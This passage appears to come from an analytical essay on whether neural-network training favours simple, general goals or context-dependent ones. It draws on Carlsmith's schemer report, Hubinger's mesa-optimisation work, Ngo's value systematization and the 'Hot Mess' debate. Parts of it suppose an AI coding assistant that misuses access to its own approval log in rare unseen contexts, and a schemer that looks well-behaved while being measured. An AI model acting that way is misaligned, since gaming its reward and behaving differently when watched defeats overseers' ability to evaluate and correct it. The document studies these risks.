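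Pakman and colleagues describe two later tests with opposite results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network made no training errors. The networks they found generalised worse than ones trained by SGD. They attributed the earlier, more favourable results to how Chiang's team had set up the starting weights and the loss. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a technique from physics to estimate how much of the parameter space each level of performance fills. In many of their models, typical settings with low training loss generalised at least as well as those found by carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the advantage over SGD disappeared once the network was wide enough.

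The two experiments used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, because random guessing soon becomes impractical with more. Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 examples of digits or clothing. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and becomes steadily less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The correction needed to make it visit all combinations equally often shows how many weight settings produce each one.

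This let them find the test accuracy that random sampling would most probably reach after fitting every training example, and compare it with gradient descent's. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. This supports a compromise in which gradient descent contributes most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more when data are plentiful, although 600 examples is still a tiny training set.

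*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis holds for networks that are deep relative to their width but fails for networks that are wide relative to their depth. The wide networks provably need gradient descent to generalise well.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a more favourable result for ReLU networks, and the proof helps explain why simple functions fill so much of the volume of parameter space. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d could compute the target, but the network in use is larger, with width W and depth D. The larger network then needs only some of its units to compute the target. If some of the spare units' weights are set so that these units have almost no influence on the output, their other weights can take many different values. Each solution in the small network therefore corresponds to a huge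 range of settings in the larger one that all compute nearly the same function. A function that needs every unit leaves no spare units whose weights can vary in this way.

Madhow and Wang show that if one picks uniformly at random among the large network's settings that fit n training examples, the error on new inputs is, with high probability, at most about

w × d × W × D / n

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The bound adapts to the smallest network that explains the data, even if nobody knows how small that is. A weaker version survives when some training labels are wrong. There is no contradiction with the negative result for wide networks. If W grows while n stays fixed, the bound eventually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

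The architecture seems to supply a large part of the bias, at least in small and medium-sized networks, and gradient descent adds an amount that depends on the data and the network's shape. To the extent that the bias comes from the architecture, changing the optimiser would do little to change which of two equally good fits a network learns. Evidence at the scale of modern language models is missing. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds beyond simplicity, and they expect its ability to learn useful internal features to be an important part of this.

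### Transformers and functions that few input changes alter

Transformers appear to have a related preference for functions with low sensitivity. The sensitivity of a Boolean function at a given input is the number of single digits that would change the output if they flipped. Averaging this over all inputs gives one number for the whole function. For functions of 7 inputs, the values range from 0 to 7:

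| Function of 7 inputs | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Always output 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first input | 1 |
| Copy the second input if the first is 1, otherwise copy the third | 1.5 |
| Choose each output by a coin flip | about 3.5 |
| Parity | 7 |

The third function contains a condition but is only slightly more sensitive than plain copying. The first input matters only when the second and third differ, and the second and third each matter only when the first input selects them. Each input therefore affects the output half the time.

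The 2023 version of the study by Mingard and colleagues reports that Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) used sensitivity to measure complexity in transformers and in LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. In both, sensitivity agreed well with other complexity measures. Mingard and colleagues also describe a similar result by De Palma and colleagues, who found that fully connected networks with random weights computed functions that were on average much less sensitive than functions chosen at random.

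Low sensitivity and short descriptions usually go together, but parity is an exception. A one-line program can compute parity by counting the ones in the input and checking whether the total is odd. But flipping any digit of any input changes the answer, so parity has the highest possible sensitivity. The five-input network that did worse than chance on parity was therefore biased against a function that is very simple to describe.

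## What these measures of simplicity say about goals

Parity has a very short program and the highest possible sensitivity, so whether it counts as simple depends on the measure. The measures can disagree partly because they describe different things, and none of them directly describes a goal:

| Measure | What it describes | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | An input-output function | The arrangement of the inputs |
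| Lempel-Ziv complexity | An input-output function | The order in which the outputs appear in the string |
| Weight norm | The parameters | The choice among weight settings that compute the same function |
| Program length | An algorithm | The programming language |

Weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Two networks can compute the same function and have very different norms. For example, if a ReLU unit has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, the norm of those two weights is about 1.4. If the weights are 10 and 0.1 instead, the unit computes the same function, but the norm is about 10.

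Program length also needs careful interpretation, because Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program for a function, and a network may run a longer one. For example, a network could add small numbers by carrying digits or by memorising a table of answers.

### Re-writing, parameter and trivial simplicity

Arguments about the goals of AI systems usually concern algorithms. In *Simplicity arguments*, part of his report on schemers, Carlsmith distinguishes three things people mean when they call a network's algorithm simple.

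*Re-writing simplicity* is the length of the code needed to write the algorithm in a language such as Python. Carlsmith attributes this notion to Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. *Parameter simplicity* is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. There is no standard way to count them, but Carlsmith prefers this notion because parameters are a resource that gradient descent actually allocates, and an algorithm that needs fewer of them leaves more for other work that earns reward.

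*Trivial simplicity* means having a higher probability at the outset. Suppose there is a murder in a town with a thousand equally likely suspects. "The murderer is a man" is "simpler" than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because more suspects fit the description. In this sense, "training favours simple goals" is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict which goals training will produce.

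Carlsmith suspects that the theoretical bound linking a function's probability to its complexity may be partly trivial, because for any probability distribution one can design a code that gives the most likely functions the shortest descriptions. He finds the sampling experiments on Boolean functions more substantive because they used a practical measure, Lempel-Ziv complexity.

Re-writing simplicity also depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

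|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

because a program in one language can run in the other with a translator attached. People often ignore c, which is reasonable when the complexities they compare differ by much more than c. But suppose a general goal takes 200 bits in language A, a conditional goal takes 240, and c is 500. The conditional goal could easily be the shorter one in language B. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that c can be arbitrarily large, and that one could even design a language that encodes a favoured answer as the single digit 0. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

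A goal's simplicity should presumably be measured in the network's own concepts. Carlsmith imagines that "maximise hydrogen" turns out to be the simplest possible long-term goal for a system with a detailed model of the world. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, it might then produce a system that pursues hydrogen, even if all its training tasks were about collecting gold coins. He doubts this prediction, and observes that people seem to find "threat" a simpler concept than "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered more in human evolution. Likewise, the concepts used most in training might become the simplest ones for the network.

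### Two contexts on a line

A small example shows why a bias towards smooth functions does not rule out conditional goals. Let a number x represent the context, with chat conversations near −1 and coding tasks near +1. Let the function's output select an aim, with −1 for "answer the question" and +1 for "make the program work".

The function f(x) = x selects opposite aims in the two contexts, but it is also very smooth, since its graph is a straight line with a slope of 1. Spectral bias would therefore do little to prevent a network from learning it. Spectral bias does discourage an aim that switches back and forth between similar inputs, such as two coding tasks at x = 0.99 and x = 1.01.

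The constant function f(x) = 1 is simpler still, but a network can learn it only if the data allow. Take f(x) = wx + b, and suppose training calls for −1 in chat and +1 in coding equally often. Adding a penalty of λw² for departing from a constant gives the total loss

(w − 1)² + b² + λw²

which is lowest at b = 0 and w = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.01, w is about 0.99, so the penalty hardly changes the result. If training calls for +1 in both contexts, the best solution is w = 0 and b = 1, the constant.

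Real training rewards actions rather than labelling aims, and one aim may produce the right actions in every training context, as the approval aim does for the coding assistant. The constant and the line can then fit equally well, because each output stands for an aim that works in its context. A preference for constants could break the tie in favour of a general goal. But if the single aim earned even slightly less reward in one context, some function that depends on x would fit the data better.

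Measured by slope, a goal with a narrow exception is far more complicated than one that differs between chat and coding. Suppose a network outputs +1 everywhere except in a tiny region inside the coding cluster, where the output drops to −1 and comes back up. If each change happens over a distance of 0.01, the slope has to reach 200. The gap is smaller under total variation, which adds up all the rises and falls. Between x = −1 and x = +1, total variation is 2 for the straight line and 4 for the exception, however narrow the exception is.

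The two solutions also differ in contexts that training never covered. At x = −3, the line gives −3, which is on the "answer the question" side, while the constant still gives +1.

### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning happens when a network relies on an easy feature that predicts the answer in training but fails elsewhere. For example, a classifier trained to tell white swans from bears could use only colour and be right almost every time, but it would mistake a polar bear for a swan. A classifier that recognised shapes would avoid that mistake, but shape is a more complicated feature.

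Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to measure how strongly networks favour simple features over complex ones. They defined a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature alone. Their simplest feature is much like the two contexts on a line. One class has values between −1 and −0.1, the other has values between 0.1 and 1, and a single cut separates them. In the more complex features, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands.

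To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples so that it no longer predicted the class. In one experiment, each example had one simple feature and up to 249 complicated ones, and each feature alone was enough to identify the class perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complicated features at once made no difference. Networks were able to learn the complicated features, reaching 100% accuracy with them when the simple feature was absent.

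The same thing happened with images. Each picture in one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each picture in the other had a 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

Networks even preferred a simple feature that was less reliable. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while every seven-band feature still allowed 100%. Networks of six sizes scored about 94 to 95% on test data. As before, shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had probably memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning the seven-band features. Tuning step sizes, batch sizes and other training settings did not solve the problem.

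This is strong evidence of simplicity bias, but it doesn't suggest that the bias favours general goals. A constant answer would have been wrong half the time in these datasets, so every network had to base its output on some feature, and the bias determined which one. If training rewarded different aims in chat and coding, one might expect a network to switch between them using whichever cue most easily separates chat from coding. That cue might be the presence of a code repository, even if what the user wants would be a better guide. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues studied two-class classifiers rather than systems that plan. They designed their data to bring out this effect, and they only conjecture that it holds widely.

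### Tasks that need complicated functions

The usual strength of simplicity bias doesn't suit every task. Teney and colleagues tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* by changing the activation function, the fixed operation that each unit applies to its input. Earlier work had found that ReLU, the standard choice, was important for simplicity bias. Instead of using ReLU, they used a program to design the function as a chain of straight segments joined at about 50 points. An inner loop trained a network from scratch with the current design, and an outer loop adjusted the design to improve accuracy on held-out data.

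They measured the complexity of a trained network's function by moving in a straight line from one training example to another and adding up the sizes of all the changes in the output along the way. This is total variation again, averaged over many such lines.

For image classification, the search brought almost no improvement over ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it ended with a slightly smoothed version that closely resembles an activation function already in wide use. But when the same networks had to predict the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, the designed activation functions did clearly better than ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complicated functions.

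They also used 16 datasets of tabular data, such as records with dates and categories, where a small change in the input, like moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. ReLU networks often did worse than decision trees, an older method that splits data at sharp thresholds, and the designed activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU networks did quite well where low complexity was best.

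The largest differences were on arithmetic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 27. A single activation function designed for 22 such tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, against 19.9% for ReLU.

Changing the activation function could also change how much a network relied on each feature. On pictures that combined digits with photographs, ReLU networks relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph gave the answer. With a different activation function, networks relied more on the photographs. Even so, the networks came to rely mainly on the simpler features if training went on long enough.

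These experiments used small, plain networks. Teney and colleagues suggest that transformers may be more flexible because their first layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, can learn almost any arrangement of the inputs. The later layers could then compute a simple function of a complicated arrangement, such as one that places chat and coding inputs far apart.

### The missing theorem

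People often explain the success of neural networks by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (preliminary version, August 2026) that this explanation has a gap. Classical theory connects the simplicity of a whole class of models to generalisation, but they know of no theorem that does the same for the simplicity of an individual model.

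The classical theory compares a model's error on the training sample, L_S(h), with its expected error on new examples, L_D(h). A class of models has low capacity if it cannot fit arbitrary labels. If a class H has finite capacity, then for any chosen ε and δ, a large enough sample guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε, for every h in H

Lower capacity gives a stronger guarantee. Capacity is a property of the class, so the models in a low-capacity class can each be very complicated. Conversely, the functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable parameter, α, but as a class they have infinite capacity.

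Large networks can fit random labels, so their capacity is too high for this guarantee to be useful. Researchers therefore point to some property of the model that training selects, such as a low weight norm or a short description, and call it simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that researchers are then relying on the word "simplicity" where they used to rely on a theorem. A description's length depends on the language, and they see no general reason why a model with a short description in one language should predict well.

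There is an important counterargument from the year before. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that existing theory already explains why large networks generalise. He uses a bound that applies to individual models. Give each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For errors measured between 0 and 1 and n independent training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

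L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Setting P(h) = 2^(−K(h)) gives short programs more weight, and ln(1/P(h)) becomes K(h) × ln 2. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model that takes 1,000 bits to describe has an expected error at most 8.3 percentage points above its training error. For a model that takes 10,000 bits, the margin is about 26 points. In practice, the size of a compressed file can replace K(h) because it is an upper limit on K(h). Wilson cites a bound of this kind that guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

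Sterkenburg and colleagues argue in a footnote that bounds of this type give a strong guarantee only if the models that fit the data also have high weights, which is an assumption about the problem. The formula supports this point, because it works for any weights chosen in advance, including ones that favour complicated models. If a function whose outputs came from coin flips is given a weight of 1/2, its margin is only 0.6 points, much tighter than for the 1,000-bit program. That margin has nothing to do with simplicity, although the bound would not make the function look accurate, since it would almost certainly fit real data badly.

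Mingard and colleagues describe a bound of this kind in similar terms, expecting a lower error when the learner's bias "in some way aligns with the data". Wilson answers that real data tend to have short descriptions and that neural networks favour functions with short descriptions. There is little disagreement about the mathematics, but Wilson regards the match between networks and data as part of a satisfactory explanation, while Sterkenburg and colleagues think the match still needs explaining.

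They consider three explanations for why simplicity helps. The world itself might be simple, which they find too sweeping. People might introduce simple patterns when they collect and organise data. Or simplicity might help only in particular domains, for reasons that researchers would have to find one domain at a time. The results on images and tabular data fit the third explanation best.

None of these explanations applies easily to goals. A bias towards simple functions helps a network predict photographs if photographs contain simple patterns. As Carlsmith notes, unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for a network to discover. Training might still produce simple goals as a side effect of a bias that is useful for learning facts. He compares this to a person who doesn't believe in objective moral truths but prefers a simple morality because simple theories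 tend to be right about other things. The missing theorem removes one reason to expect the bias that works for predictions to work for goals, but it doesn't refute the claim that training favours simple goals.

### New examples from the same source

Even where the theorems apply, they cover only new examples from the same distribution as the training data. The classical theory assumes that training and new examples are independent draws from a single probability distribution, and Wilson's bound concerns the expected error on the distribution that produced the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the classical assumption substantial, but it is not at issue in their debate, which is about networks that do well on new examples from the same source.

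This assumption is central for goals because the coding assistant's weekend run is a new kind of context. A low error rate on chat, coding work and safety tests gives no mathematical guarantee about how the assistant will behave there. The networks that classified pictures by the digit instead of the photograph did extremely well on test pictures from the same source, but failed when the digit no longer matched the class.

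Including unusual contexts in the distribution would not be enough if they were very rare, because these bounds only limit the average error over all tasks. Suppose one task in a million gives the assistant access to its own approval log, and it misuses that access every time. That would add only 0.0001% to its average error, which is far smaller than the margins in these bounds, so they could not rule it out.

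### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a goal

Even if researchers could observe the assistant in every possible context, including the dangerous ones, they would still face a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe for human behaviour. People make mistakes, so an observer who wants to learn what they value must separate their goals from how they pursue them. A player who loses at chess may have wanted to win but played badly, or may have wanted to lose and chosen moves that achieved it.

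A planner can be represented as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The reward function scores each action in each situation and plays the role of the goal. A pair (p, R) explains observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, so behaviour alone can't identify the goal.

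One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. Applied to the coding assistant, all of the following pairs produce the same behaviour:

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Finds actions that achieve its goal | Win approval |
| Finds actions that achieve the opposite of its goal | Avoid approval |
| Ignores its goal and follows the policy π | None |
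| Takes the action with the highest immediate score | Do whatever π prescribes in each situation |

The second pair reverses both the planner and the goal, and the two reversals cancel. Describing the reversals takes only a few extra bits, so this pair is about as simple as the first.

The argument for the third pair has two steps. Anyone who has a program for some pair (p, R) can get the policy by running the planner on the reward, so for a small constant c₁,

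K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

Anyone who has the policy can also write a planner that ignores its goal and returns π. Call this planner p_π, and pair it with a reward of zero everywhere:

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c₂

It follows that K(p_π, 0) is at most K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂ for every pair that fits. A planner with no real goal is therefore always among the simplest explanations, as long as the language can express these basic steps briefly. The same reasoning applies to the fourth pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these odd ones, because it has to include many details of human bias.

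These pairs resemble the three hypotheses about what training produces. The first is a planner with a general goal. The third looks like a set of heuristics, and the fourth has an extreme conditional goal, with a separate instruction for every situation. We could not tell them apart by showing that a network's behaviour has a short description.

The result has limited application to networks because it concerns an observer who knows the whole policy but nothing about the mechanism behind it. The shortest program for "follow π" might search for ways to win approval, in which case the first and third pairs would differ only in which part of the program is called the "goal". Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer of human behaviour needs extra assumptions about what people value or how they reason. With a trained network, researchers can also examine the weights, which could show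 whether the network searches for ways to reach an outcome and whether that outcome changes with the context.

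## The case that training merges many aims into one

A network's behaviour alone may not reveal its goal, but we might still be able to predict which mechanism training will produce by comparing how much information each one takes to encode. The best-known argument of this kind is that storing a separate response for each situation takes a lot of capacity as the number of situations grows, while a single planner can handle them all.

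### A planner as compressed behaviour

As the maze example showed, a general method for finding good actions can have a shorter description than the actions themselves. Hubinger and colleagues add that a planner needs less built-in knowledge if it can work out what matters in each situation when it gets there. This advantage should be largest when situations differ in their details but share a structure, as chess positions do. A classifier trained on random noise would probably gain nothing from such a method, because noise has no structure to exploit.

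Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a planner takes 10,000 bits to encode and a goal takes 50. Each heuristic takes 300 bits, plus 20 to recognise the context that triggers it. For N contexts, the totals are

planner with one goal: 10,000 + 50 = 10,050

set of heuristics: (300 + 20) × N = 320N

With 31 contexts, the heuristics take 9,920 bits and are still shorter than the planner. With 32, they take 10,240 bits and the planner becomes shorter. With 100, they take more than three times as many bits as the planner. The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the planner took 100,000 bits, it would be shorter only with 313 or more contexts.

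This comparison counts against a set of heuristics, but it doesn't rule out conditional goals. Nearly all of the reduction in bits comes from using one planner everywhere, and a planner with a conditional goal does that too. Even if each of the 100 contexts had its own 50-bit goal and 20-bit cue, the total would be 17,000 bits, about half of what the heuristics need. A single goal is shorter still, but how much that matters depends on how much complexity a conditional goal actually adds to a network.

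A second argument for the same conclusion doesn't assume that training prefers short descriptions. A network's size limits how complex its behaviour can be, so training that selects only for performance will still use the available weights as effectively as it can. Suppose the network in the example has room for 40,000 bits. Heuristics for 100 contexts would leave 8,000 bits for everything else, such as knowledge of programming languages, while a planner with one goal would leave 29,950. The network with the planner could use the extra room to earn more reward. This pressure is weak if the network has plenty of spare capacity. It also gives little reason to merge goals, because removing one 50-bit goal frees very little space.

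Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of why varied tasks might favour planners. An environment has N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can do a total of P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Some of this can go into building a planner, which then does x bits of optimisation of its own whenever it runs. Building it costs f(x). The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning responses directly, but the N situations have to share them. Each situation therefore receives

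(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this total largest. Suppose, for illustration, that f(x) = 10x. The total is then P/N + x(1 − 10/N). With fewer than 10 kinds of situation, planning costs more than it returns and the best choice is x = 0. With more than 10, each extra bit of planning helps until the training budget or the network's computing power runs out.

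They call this a toy model and admit that many of its assumptions are questionable. For example, it is unclear how to count situations. Two coding tasks have a lot in common, so a heuristic learned on one may work on the other, and the effective N could be much smaller than the number of tasks.

### Planning costs computation

A short program can be slow to run, and Hubinger and colleagues expect that a penalty on running time would favour ready-made heuristics over planners. They also point out that gradient descent has to reach a planner through small improvements, while a planner may not improve performance at all until much of its machinery is in place.

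Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) extends the argument about running time. His example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably one of the shortest sorting programs, but it is too slow to be practical. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, so any computation it uses to compare candidate plans is unavailable for running a better policy directly. Vendrov also argues that gradient descent favours weights with a low norm, which is not the same as a short description. He thinks training might well produce a loose bundle of heuristics, except on tasks such as random mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn.

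Vendrov had earlier accepted the compression argument for networks trained on a very wide range of tasks. Even then, he admitted that he knew of no explicit evidence that search with simple objectives is less complex than a bundle of heuristics when encoded in a network. Hubinger and colleagues offered no experiments either. They expected planners to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network contained one.

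John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that efficient planning rarely involves generating complete plans and throwing most of them away. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first look for a gap in their calendar, because time is their tightest constraint, and then choose whichever store is nearby. This rules out most plans without examining them. The reply made Vendrov think it more likely that networks will learn to plan, but he still rejected the compression argument. If simple solutions filled most of parameter space, he would expect that researchers could shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In practice, he wrote, performance falls dramatically after about a twofold reduction. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a network with half its directions in parameter space free to vary would already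 be a very large target for training to hit.

The limit on computation has also loosened since that exchange. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out long chains of thought before answering, so these models can spread a calculation over many steps. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that the ability to store and recall intermediate results would make planners more likely.

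Even a convincing argument that training produces planners would not establish how widely their goals apply. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for achieving it. The context could supply that goal, so the same planner could pursue different goals in different situations. The claim that training merges many aims into one therefore needs a further argument about the goals themselves.

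### Value systematization

Richard Ngo makes this argument in *Value systematization* (2023). He defines value systematization as the process by which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. He compares it to physicists coming to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, such as that lying and stealing are wrong, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake then values it only as a means, and may start to lie whenever lying does more good. Less extreme examples include extending concern for one's own circle to a far wider group, or combining separate worries about damage to nature into an identity as an environmentalist.

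Ngo expects AI systems to begin with several values that earned reward in training, and suggests how these might combine. Obedience and human morality could become "doing what the human would have wanted", which might be an improvement. Curiosity, a desire for more tools and a habit of stockpiling resources could become a desire for power over the world. The coding assistant might start with separate aims for chat, coding work and safety tests, and later treat all three as ways of winning approval.

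Two pressures determine how far this goes. One is simplicity, which Ngo connects to gradient descent's known bias towards simple solutions and to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. He calls the process "grokking values", after cases in which a network that has already fitted its training data generalises much better after further training. The other is what he calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values. Gradient descent also contributes to this, because it changes weights only slightly at each step.

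The merging could also happen through the model's own reasoning. A model might find that two of its goals conflict in a new situation and think about how to trade them off, and training might then build its conclusion into its weights. Ngo adds that this process might not start until the model faces situations unlike those in its training. In that case, developers testing the model before deployment would be examining a system whose values had not yet merged.

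A bias toward simplicity can also make a goal narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose a system has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then fine-tune it in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money now earns just as much reward, and if it is simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear. Merging and narrowing can also work together. If all but one of a system's values merge, the remaining one may be disproportionately complex, and training might remove it.

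Ngo agrees that the idea is very speculative. He notes that people systematise their morals far more than, say, their taste in food, so human morality may be a misleading guide. He also expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, since artificial networks have less need to save space than brains do. Simpler values need not make the whole system simpler, because a simple value may require complicated strategies. A utilitarian, for example, has only one value but may need a very detailed model of the world to act on it.

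### When two values conflict

Several readers questioned why a mind would merge its values. One argued, in a comment on Ngo's essay, that an agent that cares about X, Y and Z has no reason to start caring about some W that summarises them. It might use W as a shortcut in its calculations, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. The commenter added that when people systematise their values, they are usually doing moral philosophy, which has little in common with blind training by gradient descent.

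Ngo answered that separate values often give no clear guidance when they conflict. The commenter replied that people with conflicting rules hesitate, then act on whichever consideration is stronger. One can model this by scoring each action on both values, u₁ and u₂, and assuming that the person chooses the action with the highest total, u₁ + u₂. Another reader asked why a mind shouldn't go with whatever feels stronger in the moment, as people do all the time.

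Ngo replied that the scoring model only moves the problem elsewhere. The choice now depends on the exact strengths of the two values, so a slight change in either could reverse it, and the values clash in only a small part of the situations they cover. His example is a person who thinks it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks to stop it. If that person also believes that using a lever is morally no different from using one's hands, their rules support opposite answers. Ngo expects highly capable minds to have ways of noticing and correcting parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

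The reply gives a reason why a reflective agent might want to merge its values, but it is much weaker as a claim about gradient descent. A network always produces some output, even if the balance between its aims is arbitrary. Gradient descent changes that balance only if a different one would lower the loss, and conflicts that are rare in training have little effect on it. Training could also fix a recurring conflict by making the system's aims more conditional instead of merging them. Another commenter suggested adding a special case in which one rule overrides the other, much as chess experts refine their rules by learning exceptions.

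### Does greater capability bring coherence?

People who expect a single goal often expect it to emerge as systems become more capable, because an agent whose aims work against each other wastes effort. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a related prediction about how models fail. A capable planner with the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake each time, while a system without a stable goal should make different mistakes on different attempts. They divide a model's error into two parts:

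error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 8 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all of it comes from variance. Error-incoherence is the share of this error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

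Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence in several models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence was highest on the questions where models reasoned longest. To separate reasoning length from difficulty, they compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar.

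The effect of model size was more mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, and the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger transformers reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what point to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long path reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

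Critics objected to both the measure and the conclusion. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that error-incoherence is only a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1 despite its tiny errors, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0. He also reads the results on size as mixed at best. Among Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. When a small transformer imitates the optimiser badly, its bias comes from a lack of ability and does not indicate a different aim.

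The finding on reasoning length has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer choices than a short one. If so, the questions themselves would make answers more varied on longer attempts, whichever model was used.

In a reply to RobertM, the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications for AI safety. They said they had measured how consistent errors were across samples, and the revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". David Johnston defended part of their reasoning, arguing that if a system learns to plan well before it learns the right goal, its mistakes should be consistent, so inconsistent mistakes are some evidence against this. RobertM replied that a schemer could look friendly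 but incoherent while anyone was measuring it.

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "coherent". One commenter on RobertM's critique thought that Google was probably more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, because its parts worked together better, even though it can accomplish far more now. Another argued that a system must be able to coordinate many actions towards an outcome to do long, complex projects, and that AI companies are deliberately training for this ability. But a system could get much better at carrying out each project without its projects coming to serve a single aim.

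A more basic limitation is that the measure cannot distinguish general goals from conditional ones, because it compares repeated attempts at the same question. A model that reliably pursued one aim in chat and a different one in coding work would count as perfectly coherent. To test whether capability merges goals, researchers would have to check whether a model's mistakes in different contexts serve the same aim, and Hägele and colleagues did not design their experiments to do that.

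## What it costs a network to make an aim depend on context

To make a planner's aim depend on context, a network needs a way to tell contexts apart, a second aim, and a connection that determines which aim is active in each context. A trained language model already has much of this. It must distinguish a bug report from a birthday message to respond well to either, and it has concepts for most things that could serve as aims. It may therefore need to learn little more than the connection.

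### A gate with three extra parameters

Suppose the coding assistant's planner gives each possible action two scores between 0 and 1. The first, u_chat, measures how well the action would answer the user's question, and the second, u_code, measures how well it would make the program work. Let c be a feature that the network already computes, equal to 0 in chat and 1 in coding work. Two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, can combine these into a final score:

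score = ReLU(u_chat − c) + ReLU(u_code + c − 1)

In chat, c is 0, so the first term equals u_chat and the second is zero. In coding work, c is 1, so the first term is zero and the second equals u_code. This is gating, where one signal determines whether another gets through. It takes only three more parameters than adding the two scores: a weight of −1, a weight of 1 and a constant of −1.

A real network would probably spread each aim over many units. If each aim used 4,096 units and each pair of units needed its own gate, the gates would take 12,288 parameters, or about 0.00015% of a model with 8 billion.

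The switch is only as sharp as the feature that controls it. If an unfamiliar context gives c = 0.5, the planner weights the two aims equally and so pursues a mixture of them. An action that scores 0.9 on one aim and 0.3 on the other then gets a final score of 0.6, and an action that scores 0.7 on both gets 0.7.

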